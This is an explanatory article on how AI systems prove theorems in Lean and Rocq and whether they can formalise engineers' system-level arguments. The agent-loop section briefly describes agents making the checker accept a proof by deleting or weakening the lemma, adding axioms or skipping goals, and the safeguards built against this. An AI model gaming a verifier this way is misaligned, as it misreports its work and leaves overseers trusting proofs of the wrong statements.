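# AI theorem proving in Lean and Rocq (Coq), and whether it can formalise engineers' arguments about whole systems

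## What Lean and Rocq check, and what engineers argue

Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are proof assistants. A user writes definitions, claims and proofs in a formal language, and the program mechanically checks every step of each proof. Mathematicians use both programs to confirm theorems whose proofs are too long or intricate for human referees to check with confidence. Computer scientists use them to prove that software behaves as intended on every input, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. For decades specialists wrote these proofs slowly by hand, but language models now write many of them. Engineers can usually explain why a system they built works, but the explanation is usually a few sentences long and rarely a proof. Whether AI could turn it into a complete formal proof depends on what a proof assistant checks and what the engineer's explanation leaves out.

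### A counter that stops at 100

The following Lean file defines a counter that goes up by one until it reaches 100 and then stays there. It also proves that an increment never takes the counter past 100.

```lean
def increment (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < 100 then n + 1 else n

theorem increment_le_cap (n : Nat) (h : n ≤ 100) :
    increment n ≤ 100 := by
  unfold increment
  split
  · omega
  · exact h
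```

The first two lines define `increment`, which takes and returns a value of type `Nat`, the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theorem is that for any natural number `n`, if `n` is at most 100 (the assumption named `h`), then `increment n` is at most 100. Without `h` the claim is false, because `increment 150` is 150.

Everything after `by` is the proof, made up of commands called tactics, each of which builds part of it. Lean displays a goal, here `increment n ≤ 100`, and each tactic either closes the goal or replaces it with others, usually simpler. `unfold` replaces the name `increment` with its definition. `split` creates a goal for each branch of the `if`: `n + 1 ≤ 100`, with the added assumption that `n` is below 100, and `n ≤ 100`, with the added assumption that it is not. `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, closes the first goal. The second is identical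 to the assumption `h`, so `exact h` closes it. Rocq proofs work the same way, and Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, describe a finished proof as a tree, with the theorem at the root, the subgoals as nodes and the tactics as edges.

Users don't have to trust Lean's tactics, because each tactic produces part of a proof term, a fully explicit version of the argument in Lean's core language, and a small program called the kernel checks that term. If `omega` had a bug and built a faulty term, the kernel would reject it, which is why Lean's reference manual can state that "bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness" of the system. The kernel applies the same checks whether a person or a language model chose the tactics. Programmers have also written independent kernels for Lean, including one in Rust and one in Lean itself, because, as a 2026 talk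 by the Lean developers explains, a disagreement between two kernels exposes a bug that neither would catch alone.

A user who does not yet have a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then issues a warning but treats the theorem as proved and lets later proofs use it. This lets users lay out a long argument as a chain of lemmas and prove them one at a time, but the argument is incomplete until every `sorry` is gone. Rocq's equivalent is `Admitted`, which, according to *Proof handling*, a chapter of an older Coq manual, gives up the proof and declares the goal an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Any proof that uses a false axiom is worthless. In Lean, the command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, and the Lean manual advises readers to check that only three standard ones appear. If the list includes `sorryAx`, a proof is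 missing either in the theorem itself or in something it depends on.

### Propositions as types

In an ordinary programming language, types classify data, so 7 has type `Nat` and a piece of text has another type. Lean and Rocq extend this to logic by treating a proposition as a type and its proofs as the things that have that type. In the example, `h` has type `n ≤ 100`, and the theorem is a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is at most 100, and returns a proof that the incremented number is at most 100. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a program has the type it declares, which compilers do routinely. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) traces its use in proof assistants to Automath, which Nicolaas de Bruijn designed in 1967.

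Checking a proof is easy because the proof term spells out every step, and the kernel only has to confirm that each step follows from a fixed set of rules. Finding the term is hard. Church and Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Even when one does, many tactics and thousands of earlier lemmas may apply at each goal, and a tactic that works can leave the user with a harder goal than before. Often the decisive step is to come up with a stronger statement than the one wanted, because the stronger one can be proved by induction directly.

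Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand created Coq (now Rocq) in 1984. It uses a constructive logic, in which a proof that something exists normally shows how to build it. Its best-known results are large separate projects: a verified C compiler, the four-colour theorem in about 60,000 lines, and the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory, which took six years and about 150,000 lines. Lean dates from 2013. Its founder, Leonardo de Moura, had earlier built Z3, a fully automatic solver, and found that small edits to a program could break the solver's proofs about it. Lean was an attempt to combine automatic and interactive proving. It used the classical logic of everyday mathematics from the start and attracted mathematicians, whose shared library, Mathlib, has more than a million lines, according to Lean's home page. Both systems are used for software and mathematics. Amazon uses Lean to verify Cedar,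 the language in which its cloud customers write access rules, and plenty of mathematics has been formalised in Rocq.

### Five terms

A specification is a formal statement of what a program or system must do. In the counter file, the specification is `increment n ≤ 100` under the assumption `h`. This specification is weak because a function that always returned 0 would also satisfy it.

A formal model is a mathematical description of the code, machine or surroundings that a proof is about. If the counter belongs to a real device, the Lean definition is a simplified model of it. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but a counter in a chip might occupy only eight bits. The model also leaves out anything else that could change `n` between two increments, such as an interrupt on a processor.

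An invariant is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. For a counter that starts at 0, "at most 100" is an invariant because 0 satisfies it and, by the theorem, no increment breaks it.

Refinement is a proved relation between two descriptions of a system, in which the more abstract one allows everything the more concrete one does. The best-known example comes from seL4, a microkernel, which is the small innermost part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) described its scheduler, which decides what runs next, at three levels. The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any task that is ready to run, or none. The executable specification fixes a policy of searching through queues in order of priority. The C code carries out that search with pointers and linked lists.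 Refinement means that the abstract specification allows whatever the C code picks, so for a large class of properties, a proof about the short abstract specification also holds for the C code.

The trusted base is everything that people must assume is correct, without proof, for a checked proof to mean what they think it means. It includes the kernel and the match between the formal statement and the intended one. The Lean manual states this second condition for every theorem that Lean's kernel accepts.

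### What proof by hand cost

CompCert is a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into machine code, and it comes with a Rocq proof that the machine code behaves as the source prescribes. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) put the whole development at 42,000 lines and about three person-years. The compiler's own algorithms made up 14% of those lines, formal definitions of what programs in each language mean made up 10%, and the correctness proof made up 76%, or more than five lines of proof per line of compiler. As the project grew, the figures rose to 50,000 lines and four person-years in *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011), then to 100,000 lines and six person-years in *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016), by which time the compiler had gone from 14 passes to 20. Part of the work was verifying plain translations that the compiler literature treats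 as obvious, many of which Leroy found "surprisingly tricky to formally prove correct".

seL4 cost more. Its 8,700 lines of C needed 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle/HOL, a third proof assistant, and about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and 11 into the kernel's own proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, converts this to 23 lines of proof and half a person-day per line of code. The true ratio is a little worse, since Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts only 7,500 of those lines as verified. Writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years. Klein (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, put the price of kernel and proof together at $362 per line, well below the industry's rule of thumb of $1,000 for a lower grade of security certification.

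The refinement from abstract to executable specification took eight person-years, 80% of which went into establishing invariants. Every operation in the kernel has to preserve each invariant, even if the two are unrelated, so a small change can require a lot of new proof work. One late feature touched less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to re-verify. Heiser (2026) describes the effort as growing with the square of the specification's size. Breaking a system into modules could slow that growth, but the functions of a microkernel depend on one another too closely to separate.

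Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof then uncovered 144 more. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification and similar slips, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Kleppmann argues that for most systems, bugs still cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and that few companies ever tried such proofs.

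Both proofs also depend on things they do not prove. Leroy lists what a user of CompCert must still trust: the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, the parser, assembler and linker (all unverified in 2009), the tools that turn the Rocq development into a running program, and Rocq itself. Leroy worries least about Rocq and most about the formal definitions, because no proof can show that a mathematical definition of C matches the C that programmers write. The 2009 seL4 proof depended on the correctness of the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code, the code that manages the processor's caches, and the hardware. According to seL4's website, the proofs now extend to the binary code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

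### What an engineer argues

The seL4 work also contains a good example of an engineer's argument. Klein and colleagues summarised in simplified prose one chain of invariants they had proved, which together make it safe to delete an object. The kernel controls memory through capabilities, tokens that each point to an object and give rights over it, and it records in a tree which capability came from which. The kernel must not reuse a region of memory while anything still points into it. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel only checks whether the region's capability has any children in the tree.

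The kernel can safely reuse the region's memory if the region's own capability has no children. For any object that refers to other objects, a capability to it exists somewhere, and any capability to an object inside the region must descend from the region's own capability. So if that capability has no children, no object inside refers to anything. In seL4, if one object points to another, the second also holds a reference that leads back to the first. An object that refers to nothing therefore has nothing pointing to it.

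An engineer could give this explanation at a whiteboard in a minute or two. To prove it, the team had to state each "must" as an invariant and show that every kernel operation preserves it. They also had to do this for invariants about the pointers that represent the tree. The whole proof contains more than 150 invariants. The kernel reads its own memory through hardware that translates addresses. The team's model did not require a proof that this view of memory stays consistent, so they argued it "only informally".

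Most engineering reasoning is a short, informal causal story like this one about why a system works, and it rests on mostly unwritten assumptions about code, hardware, physics and people. Suppose the capped counter is in a hospital infusion pump, and its designer says the pump cannot give a patient more than 100 doses a day because the software counts the doses and the count stops at 100. The Lean theorem proves that the count stops at 100, but that would still be true if the pump kept dosing afterwards. The designer's conclusion also requires the code to check the count before every dose, with no other path through the software to the motor. The count must survive a power cut, each turn of the motor must deliver one dose whatever the pressure in the line, and a nurse faced with a locked pump must not be able to clear the count by restarting it. The designer may well believe all of this and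 say so when asked. Safety engineers write some of it down in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, but rarely in a form that a proof assistant could read.

To formalise an engineer's understanding of a whole system, AI would therefore have to do two things. It would have to supply the missing proof steps once somebody has fixed the definitions and the theorem, and it would have to supply the missing statements and assumptions, so that the theorem is about the pump and not only about a number. The kernel checks every attempted proof, so an AI system can keep trying until one passes, but the kernel reports no error when an assumption about the nurse is missing. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification as proofs become easier to produce, and he considers that progress because a specification is far quicker to write than a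 proof. That is surely right for a sorting routine, but it is less clear for the pump, whose specification has to cover the motor, the tubing and conditions on a ward at night.

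## How AI systems find proofs

AI has made the most progress on writing proof steps after somebody has fixed the definitions and the theorem. In 2019, a neural network trained on Rocq proofs proved about one in eight theorems from a standard test collection. In 2026, a general-purpose coding agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of one of the hardest Rocq libraries. The methods differ mainly in how much of a proof the model writes before the proof assistant checks it, and in what information the model gets back when the check fails.

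### One tactic at a time

The earliest learned provers built proofs step by step, as a person does in a proof assistant. A model takes the current goal and its assumptions and suggests a tactic, the proof assistant runs it, and the process repeats on the remaining goals. Researchers trained such models on existing proofs, often from CoqGym, a collection of 71,000 human-written Rocq proofs. Since many suggestions fail or don't lead to a proof, a search program keeps a tree of partial proofs and chooses which one to extend next.

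Long proofs are the hardest for this method, because mistakes accumulate and the scores that guide the search can favour short paths. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a system of this kind for seL4's proofs that succeeded on 77% of theorems overall, but on only about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

### A whole proof at once

A language model can also write the entire proof at once, which lets it follow a plan from start to finish. But the proof assistant rejects the script if even one name is wrong. The paper on PALM, a 2024 system, reports that language models tend to get the outline of a proof right and basic details wrong, for example by citing lemmas that do not exist. PALM therefore repairs the script by fixed rules. It replaces invalid references, corrects the layout of the branches and runs CoqHammer, a plug-in that calls fully automatic provers,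 on goals that still fail. These rules do not help when the plan itself is wrong, for example when the proof does induction on the wrong variable. Cobblestone, a later system, keeps the parts of a failed proof that work and tries again on the rest.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) collects the published scores of earlier Rocq systems, which range from 12% to 48%. This table lists seven of them.

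| System | Method | Theorems tried | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTactic (2019) | predicted tactics with search | 13,137 from CoqGym | 12.2% |
| Proverbot9001 (2020) | predicted tactics with search | 501 from CompCert | 19.4% |
| Graph2Tac (2024) | predicted tactics with search | 2,000 from public Rocq packages | 26.1% |
| PALM (2024) | whole proof, then repair | 10,842 from CoqGym | 40.4% |
| COPRA (2024) | language model suggests tactics and backtracks | 118 from CompCert | 48.3% |
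| Rango (2025) | language model suggests tactics after retrieving similar proofs | 10,396 from CoqStoq | 32.0% |
| Cobblestone (2026) | whole proof, split into parts | 100 from CoqGym | 48% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the systems attempted different theorems and some scores exclude help from automatic solvers. Almost all the theorems concern mathematics, data types or sequential programs. Few involve threads that share memory, where proofs about real software are hardest.

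### AlphaProof: the checker as reward

People have written a limited number of formal proofs for models to learn from. Reinforcement learning gets around this by having a model attempt problems, checking its proofs with the proof assistant, and strengthening whatever led to success. The best-documented example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for Lean, described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025).

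AlphaProof treats proving as a game. A position is Lean's list of open goals and assumptions, and a move is a tactic, written as text. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits a goal into independent subgoals with scores G₁ to Gₙ, the position scores min(G₁, …, Gₙ), the score of the subgoal with the longest proof. The proof about the counter that stops at 100 uses four tactics but scores −3, because its longest branch has three tactics. Taking the minimum instead of the sum encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

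A network with 3 billion parameters takes the current proof state as input and produces a list of promising tactics and an estimate of the score still to come. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, adds branches for these tactics and uses the estimate to choose which branches to extend. The search needs only one working tactic for each goal, but if that tactic splits the goal into subgoals, the search has to prove all of them.

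Training had three stages. The network first learned to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 human proof steps from Mathlib. The main stage needed far more problems than anyone had written in Lean, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into around 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the proofs and disproofs it found became training data for the next round. This took about 80,000 days of computing on a single TPU, Google's AI chip, or 20 days on 4,000 of them.

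Many of the translations did not match the original problems. This hardly affected training, since a mistranslated problem is still a formal statement to practise on, but it would matter a great deal to an engineer who wanted a proof about a particular pump.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. A language model writes a large set of these variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and the same learning process runs on them until the network can solve the original. On past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two TPU-minutes of search per problem, 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours, and 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of this extra training. It solved more than 70% of the number theory and algebra problems but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

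At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, human experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean. Four of them asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, each after two to three days of extra training, but not the two combinatorics problems. One of the three was the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

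Reinforcement learning of this kind has since become much cheaper to use. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) presents a free model that activates 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters at a time. Mistral trained it both to submit a proof or disproof, read Lean's errors and try again, and to work in a project as a programmer would, editing files, running commands and looking up goals. It solves every problem in miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems on which systems before AlphaProof scored around 40%. On PutnamBench, drawn from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, it solves 587 of 672 problems when allowed 4 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt, 493 with a million, 244 with 200,000 and 44 with 50,000. Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem, against an estimated $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5, which solved seven fewer.

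Competition problems no longer separate good provers from very good ones. Leanstral scores 87% on FATE-H, a set of graduate-level algebra problems, but 34% on the PhD-level FATE-X. Work inside a large, active project is still harder for it than a self-contained problem. On FLTEval, whose tasks come from real changes to the project formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, it completes 28.9% of tasks on the first attempt and 43.2% within eight.

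### The agent loop

Most recent systems use a general coding agent, the same kind of tool that programmers use to write ordinary software. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an account from 2025 of formalising a research paper with Anthropic's Claude Code, describes the routine: run the build, read the errors, think about what might be wrong, and try to fix it. In pseudocode, with the safeguards that later systems added, it looks like this:

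```text
prove(lemma):
    feedback = none
    repeat up to 30 times:
        the agent reads the feedback, searches the project
            and writes a complete proof of the lemma
        if the edit skips a goal, adds an axiom or changes the statement:
            feedback = the rule it broke
        else if the proof assistant accepts the file:
            return the proof
        else:
            feedback = the failing line, the error and the open goal
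    return "not proved"
```

This loop sends the error back to the model, which can correct a name, look for another lemma or abandon the plan, whereas PALM applies fixed repairs. The check on the statement is there because, as Kan and colleagues note, an agent that can edit the file freely can get the proof assistant to accept it by deleting or weakening the lemma.

AutoRocq, by Tu and colleagues, falls between the old methods and this one. Like the old methods, it works one tactic at a time, but its language model, GPT-4.1, decides when to pause and search Rocq's libraries for a useful fact. It proved 48.0% of 1,717 lemmas from mathematical libraries and 30.9% of 641 lemmas that the team extracted from C programs. On 60 lemmas about Linux kernel functions, such as those that copy strings and move memory, it proved 12, or 18 with CoqHammer's help. The library search helped most, raising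 the number proved from 21 to 31 on a sample of 70 lemmas from C programs.

Comparing the same model with and without an agent loop shows most clearly how much the loop contributes. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of 423 Lean tasks, each of which required it to write a program and prove that the program met a formal specification. With five tries, no reasoning and no tools, it solved 24.6%. In an agent loop with reasoning and a search tool for Mathlib, it solved 60.3% within 10 calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. On the hardest group, 62 tasks about arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography, it had solved 20 after 20 calls, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Weaker models gained much less from extra calls. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had solved only 24.6% of the tasks after 50 calls.

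Yao also tried to bring back tree search, with one agent choosing strategies and others carrying them out. The versions with GPT-5.4 solved between 66% and 88% of the tasks, compared with 95.0% for the plain loop. In the early versions, each new agent lacked the previous agent's history of searches and failed attempts, and spent most of its turns repeating them. The best version gave new agents that history, and on the hardest tasks it was ahead of the plain loop for a while before falling behind.

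RAIN keeps the loop simple and improves the feedback. When run from the command line, Rocq stops at the first error and reports the failing line but not the goal at that point. RAIN reruns the file with a query just before that line to recover the goal and assumptions. It then temporarily skips the broken branch so that Rocq can report errors in later branches. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, a cheap model, RAIN proved 84 of 93 theorems from CoqStoq in a single run, while PALM with the same model proved 61 in 40 tries. On another set of 71 theorems, RAIN proved 68 and Cobblestone proved 38.

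RAIN's advantage nearly disappears against general coding agents. OpenAI's agent Codex succeeded 94.7% of the time and RAIN 92.7% over ten runs per theorem with GPT-5.4. RAIN is cheaper, at 1.4 cents per theorem with the DeepSeek model, compared with 2.8 cents for Claude Code. Zhou and colleagues report that RAIN's success rate per run fell from 95.7% on theorems whose human proofs took up to 30 steps to 51.8% on theorems with longer proofs, though there were only 11 of the latter.

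### Aria

The most complete result so far comes from Aria, which Kan and colleagues built by running the loop around Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7. Their main target was Iris, a Rocq library for proofs about programs whose threads share memory. Iris is a separation logic, so a proof can treat separate regions of memory independently. Many verification projects build on Iris, including RustBelt, which proves that the core of the programming language Rust is safe. Proving a single lemma in Iris can take an expert hours or days.

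The team deleted the proof of every lemma in Iris's four core modules and left the statements, definitions and imported libraries in place. Aria then ran for about 380 hours (16 days) without human intervention once started. It had up to 30 tries per lemma, and each retry continued the same conversation, so earlier attempts stayed in the model's context. The surrounding program stopped any tactic that ran for more than 300 seconds and blocked edits that imported extra libraries. Aria proved every lemma in the four modules and in three other collections of proofs.

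| Body of proofs | Lemmas, all proved | Proved at first attempt | Most retries on one lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four core modules of Iris (Rocq) | 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Rust standard libraries in RustBelt (Rocq) | 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, on regular languages (Rocq) | 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Three files missing from the Lean port of Iris | 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

Iris lemmas took a little over five minutes on average, and the slowest took 4.7 hours. The slowest proof overall took 5.8 hours. It was in reglang, otherwise the easiest of the Rocq collections, and concerns a construction for two-way automata, which are machines that can move back and forth over their input.

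Reglang also offers the fairest comparison with earlier language-model provers, which proved barely one in eight of its theorems. Kan and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent's freedom to choose its own strategy. But they compare Aria with published scores from older models, so some of the gain must come from the newer model. The RAIN experiments help to separate the effect of the agent from that of the model. PALM's method with a 2026 model proved 66% of the CoqStoq sample, far more than such systems used to prove, and the agent loop with the same model scored 25 percentage points higher.

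The choice of model matters most on long proofs. The open model Kimi K2.6 also proved all 40 lemmas in a test on short Iris proofs, but it took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7. Elsewhere in the library, Kimi often failed on lemmas with proofs longer than about 50 lines, while Opus wrote correct proofs of more than 200 lines. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, so current models would probably fail less often than those in all these experiments.

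### Had the models seen the proofs before?

Iris, RustBelt and reglang are all public, and Opus 4.7's training data may well include them. Kan and colleagues blocked access to the network and the project's version history so that Aria could not look up the deleted proofs. They report that its proofs differ from the originals, apart from trivial one-line cases. This rules out word-for-word copying, but the model may still have reproduced the idea of a proof from its training data in a different form.

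The 72 lemmas for the Lean port are meant to close this gap, since nobody had yet added Lean proofs of them to the port. But the port restates results already in the Rocq version of Iris, and the Rocq proofs of the corresponding lemmas are public. Aria's success on these lemmas therefore shows that it could prove known results in Lean without Lean proofs of them to copy.

RAIN's results on newer theorems are a better test of whether memory explains its success. Parcas, a Rocq project about the running time of parallel programs, first appeared online on 29 May 2026, five weeks after DeepSeek released the model that RAIN used. On 100 theorems from Parcas, RAIN succeeded in 93.3% of runs, compared with 89.8% on the older public theorems. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because RAIN could read the source code of Parcas's supporting libraries, which it could not do in the earlier test.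 Still, the lack of a sharp drop suggests that memory doesn't explain most of the success.

### Why a checker helps so much

A proof assistant checks each attempt automatically, so wrong attempts do little harm. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of writing a correct proof on each independent try, the chance that at least one of 30 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The checker identifies any correct proof, which a person would otherwise have to find among plausible failures. In practice the tries are not independent. Error messages improve later attempts, but an agent can also get stuck on a bad plan, which Yao suspects is why progress on the cryptography tasks was slow for 20 calls and then sudden.

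The same verdict can also serve as the reward in training, because it does not depend on a human grader or another model's opinion. A system can produce its own training data as long as it has statements to prove. Lean's strictness is tiring for people, but it suits an agent because every rejection comes with details. Once a lemma passes, later proofs can use it without anyone reading its proof, so doubt does not accumulate over a long project as it does over a long informal argument.

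### What the loop takes as given

In each of Aria's tests, people had already written the statements and definitions. Iris's developers have refined theirs for more than a decade and divided the theory into thousands of lemmas, most small enough to prove in minutes. That division is part of finding a proof. The missing files of the Lean port use 72 lemmas to cover what the Rocq version covers in 49, and Aria's first-attempt success rate was 90.3% on the smaller Lean lemmas and 75.5% on the larger Rocq ones. In seL4, most of the work in the first refinement proof went into establishing invariants, which people first had to devise. If an agent is given a finished list of lemmas, the test does not measure whether it can divide a theory or devise invariants itself.

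Results are harder to interpret when AI also writes the statements to be proved. Tu and colleagues had language models propose the loop invariants for AutoRocq's C programs, and screened them with tests that can refute an invariant but cannot prove one. They note that nobody knows whether all 641 resulting lemmas are provable, so AutoRocq may have failed on some because they cannot be proved. Mistral had Leanstral guess from Rust code what the programmers intended, state that as a property, and try to prove or disprove it. Across 57 repositories, this turned up 47 violated properties. Eleven pointed to genuine bugs, five of them previously unreported. The other 36 were presumably properties that the programmers had never intended the code to have.

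Galois' account of using Claude Code for a whole Lean project lists proving theorems as one of five tasks, alongside choosing the concepts, expressing them in Lean, breaking up large theorems and working out why something failed. The agent could help with all five, but more than 60% of the Lean code it wrote was definitions, which an expert would still have to audit by hand. It occasionally misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and relied on those comments later, while Lean reported no error. An expert spent so long undoing these mistakes that the project probably took longer than it would have by hand.

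## Formalising arguments that mathematicians have written down

Mathematicians write proofs to convince sceptical experts of every step, so a published proof is the easiest kind of informal argument to formalise. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) nevertheless describes the work as "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. According to the startup Math, Inc. (2026), the largest projects by human teams can take a decade or longer and rarely exceed 500,000 lines. Its AI system, Gauss, produced a 3,500-line formalisation in June 2025 and one of about 200,000 lines in February 2026. Between August and November 2026, three AI projects each produced at least 13 million lines of Lean.

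### From a sentence to a Lean file

Autoformalisation means using AI to translate informal statements and arguments into a proof assistant's language. Naskrecki's *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* distinguishes translating a statement from finding a proof of it. Lean can check the proof, but not whether the translated statement has the intended meaning.

Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime number shows both tasks on a small scale. In a modern version, it takes two sentences. Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to n and add 1. Any prime that divides the result must be larger than n. A first draft in Lean might look like this:

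```lean
import Mathlib

theorem larger_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p := by
  have not_one : n.factorial + 1 ≠ 1 := sorry
  obtain ⟨p, prime, divides⟩ := Nat.exists_prime_and_dvd not_one
  have larger : n < p := sorry
  exact ⟨p, prime, larger⟩
```

The theorem line already involves a choice, because it restates "there is no largest prime" as "for every n there is a prime p larger than n". The `obtain` line uses a Mathlib lemma that every natural number except 1 has a prime divisor. Each `sorry` marks a step that Euclid's readers fill in for themselves. The first is that the product plus 1 isn't 1, which few textbooks would mention, but the lemma does not apply without it. The second is that p is larger than n. If p were n or smaller, it would divide both the product and the product plus 1, so it would divide their difference, which is 1, and no prime divides 1.

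Formalising a research proof takes the same steps, but with thousands of theorems. The translator first has to define every object in the argument that the library lacks. The translator then splits the argument into separate statements and records which ones depend on which in a dependency graph. Finally, the translator proves each statement, adding a new one to the graph wherever the original skips a step.

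Until recently, people did most of the planning. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, comparing the mathematician to a program manager who sets the architecture while others fill the holes. Gauss's largest project began with a team of mathematicians, who wrote a detailed plan of Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight dimensions and translated part of it into Lean. Gauss then helped finish the eight-dimensional case in five days and the much longer 24-dimensional case in two weeks, according to EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI*.

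### Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. It ran to 129 pages, and an earlier version contained a gap that took a year to repair. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise the theorem in Lean since 2024. The project is funded until 2029, and its goal for that period was only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of Claude agents had formalised the entire proof in 11 days.

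The proof works by contradiction. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution for some prime p of at least 5, the numbers would define a certain elliptic curve, the Frey curve. Wiles's method shows that the Frey curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric kind of function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then yields a second modular form, so simple that mathematicians can list all the candidates, and the list is empty. In outline, the top of the dependency graph looks like this:

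```text
Fermat's Last Theorem
├── the Frey curve meets a technical condition (Mazur)
├── the Frey curve corresponds to a modular form (Wiles, Taylor)
│   └── a starting point for Wiles's method (Langlands, Tunnell)
└── a much simpler modular form would also have to exist (Ribet)
```

The agents' first attempts failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from those attempts.

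The attempt that succeeded used Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Peng also works at Anthropic. Prove2Me keeps the dependency graph outside any single agent's memory. Each node, or card, holds one theorem statement, a description in ordinary language and, once an agent has found one, a proof. Agents consulted the graph to choose what to prove next, so an agent that had forgotten the plan could recover it. They also searched the descriptions for results they could reuse. Prove2Me stores statements and proofs in separate files, which makes checking faster and lets an agent use a theorem before anyone has proved it. Dozens of agents could therefore work on distant parts of the argument at once.

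People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the final theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities. The agents adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's, and wrote the rest. They proved about 30,300 theorems in 13 million lines of Lean, and the final proof uses about 29,500 of those theorems. That is about 100,000 lines for each page of Wiles's paper, but the ratio is misleading because the agents also had to formalise the decades of earlier work that the paper cites.

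The agents often greatly overestimated the remaining work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, their shared plan on the morning of the fifth day allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step that one agent had estimated would take weeks took another just over two hours, mostly because the second agent had already proved the hard part in a different form.

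Working from unproved statements is risky because some may be false, and the agents may not find out until they try to prove them. Agents therefore usually checked one another's statements before anyone worked on them. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma because it assumed that two maps must be equal if they agree after multiplication by a number r. This fails for the objects in question, just as it fails on a clock face, where doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6. Another agent objected, and the first rechecked its argument and found the mistake. That morning, a reviewer had approved a different false lemma, and another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

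Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved before anyone had checked the proof from end to end. The platform checks each card on the assumption that the cards below it are true, so two theorems that each relied on the other could both pass. The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform, and the day after that it built them as a single Lean project. The build confirmed that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no `sorry`. The team also ran comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, which confirmed that the theorem matches a reference statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. An independent kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof.

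A reader who wants to know what the 13 million lines prove needs to understand only the final statement. Mathlib already had one, which, with its definitions written out, is a single line:

```lean
∀ n ≥ 3, ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ≠ 0 → b ≠ 0 → c ≠ 0 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This line mentions only natural numbers, addition and powers. The agents' definitions of modular forms, elliptic curves and everything else appear only in the proof. If one of them is unusual or even wrong, the theorem still holds, because the kernel has checked the reasoning from the axioms to this line.

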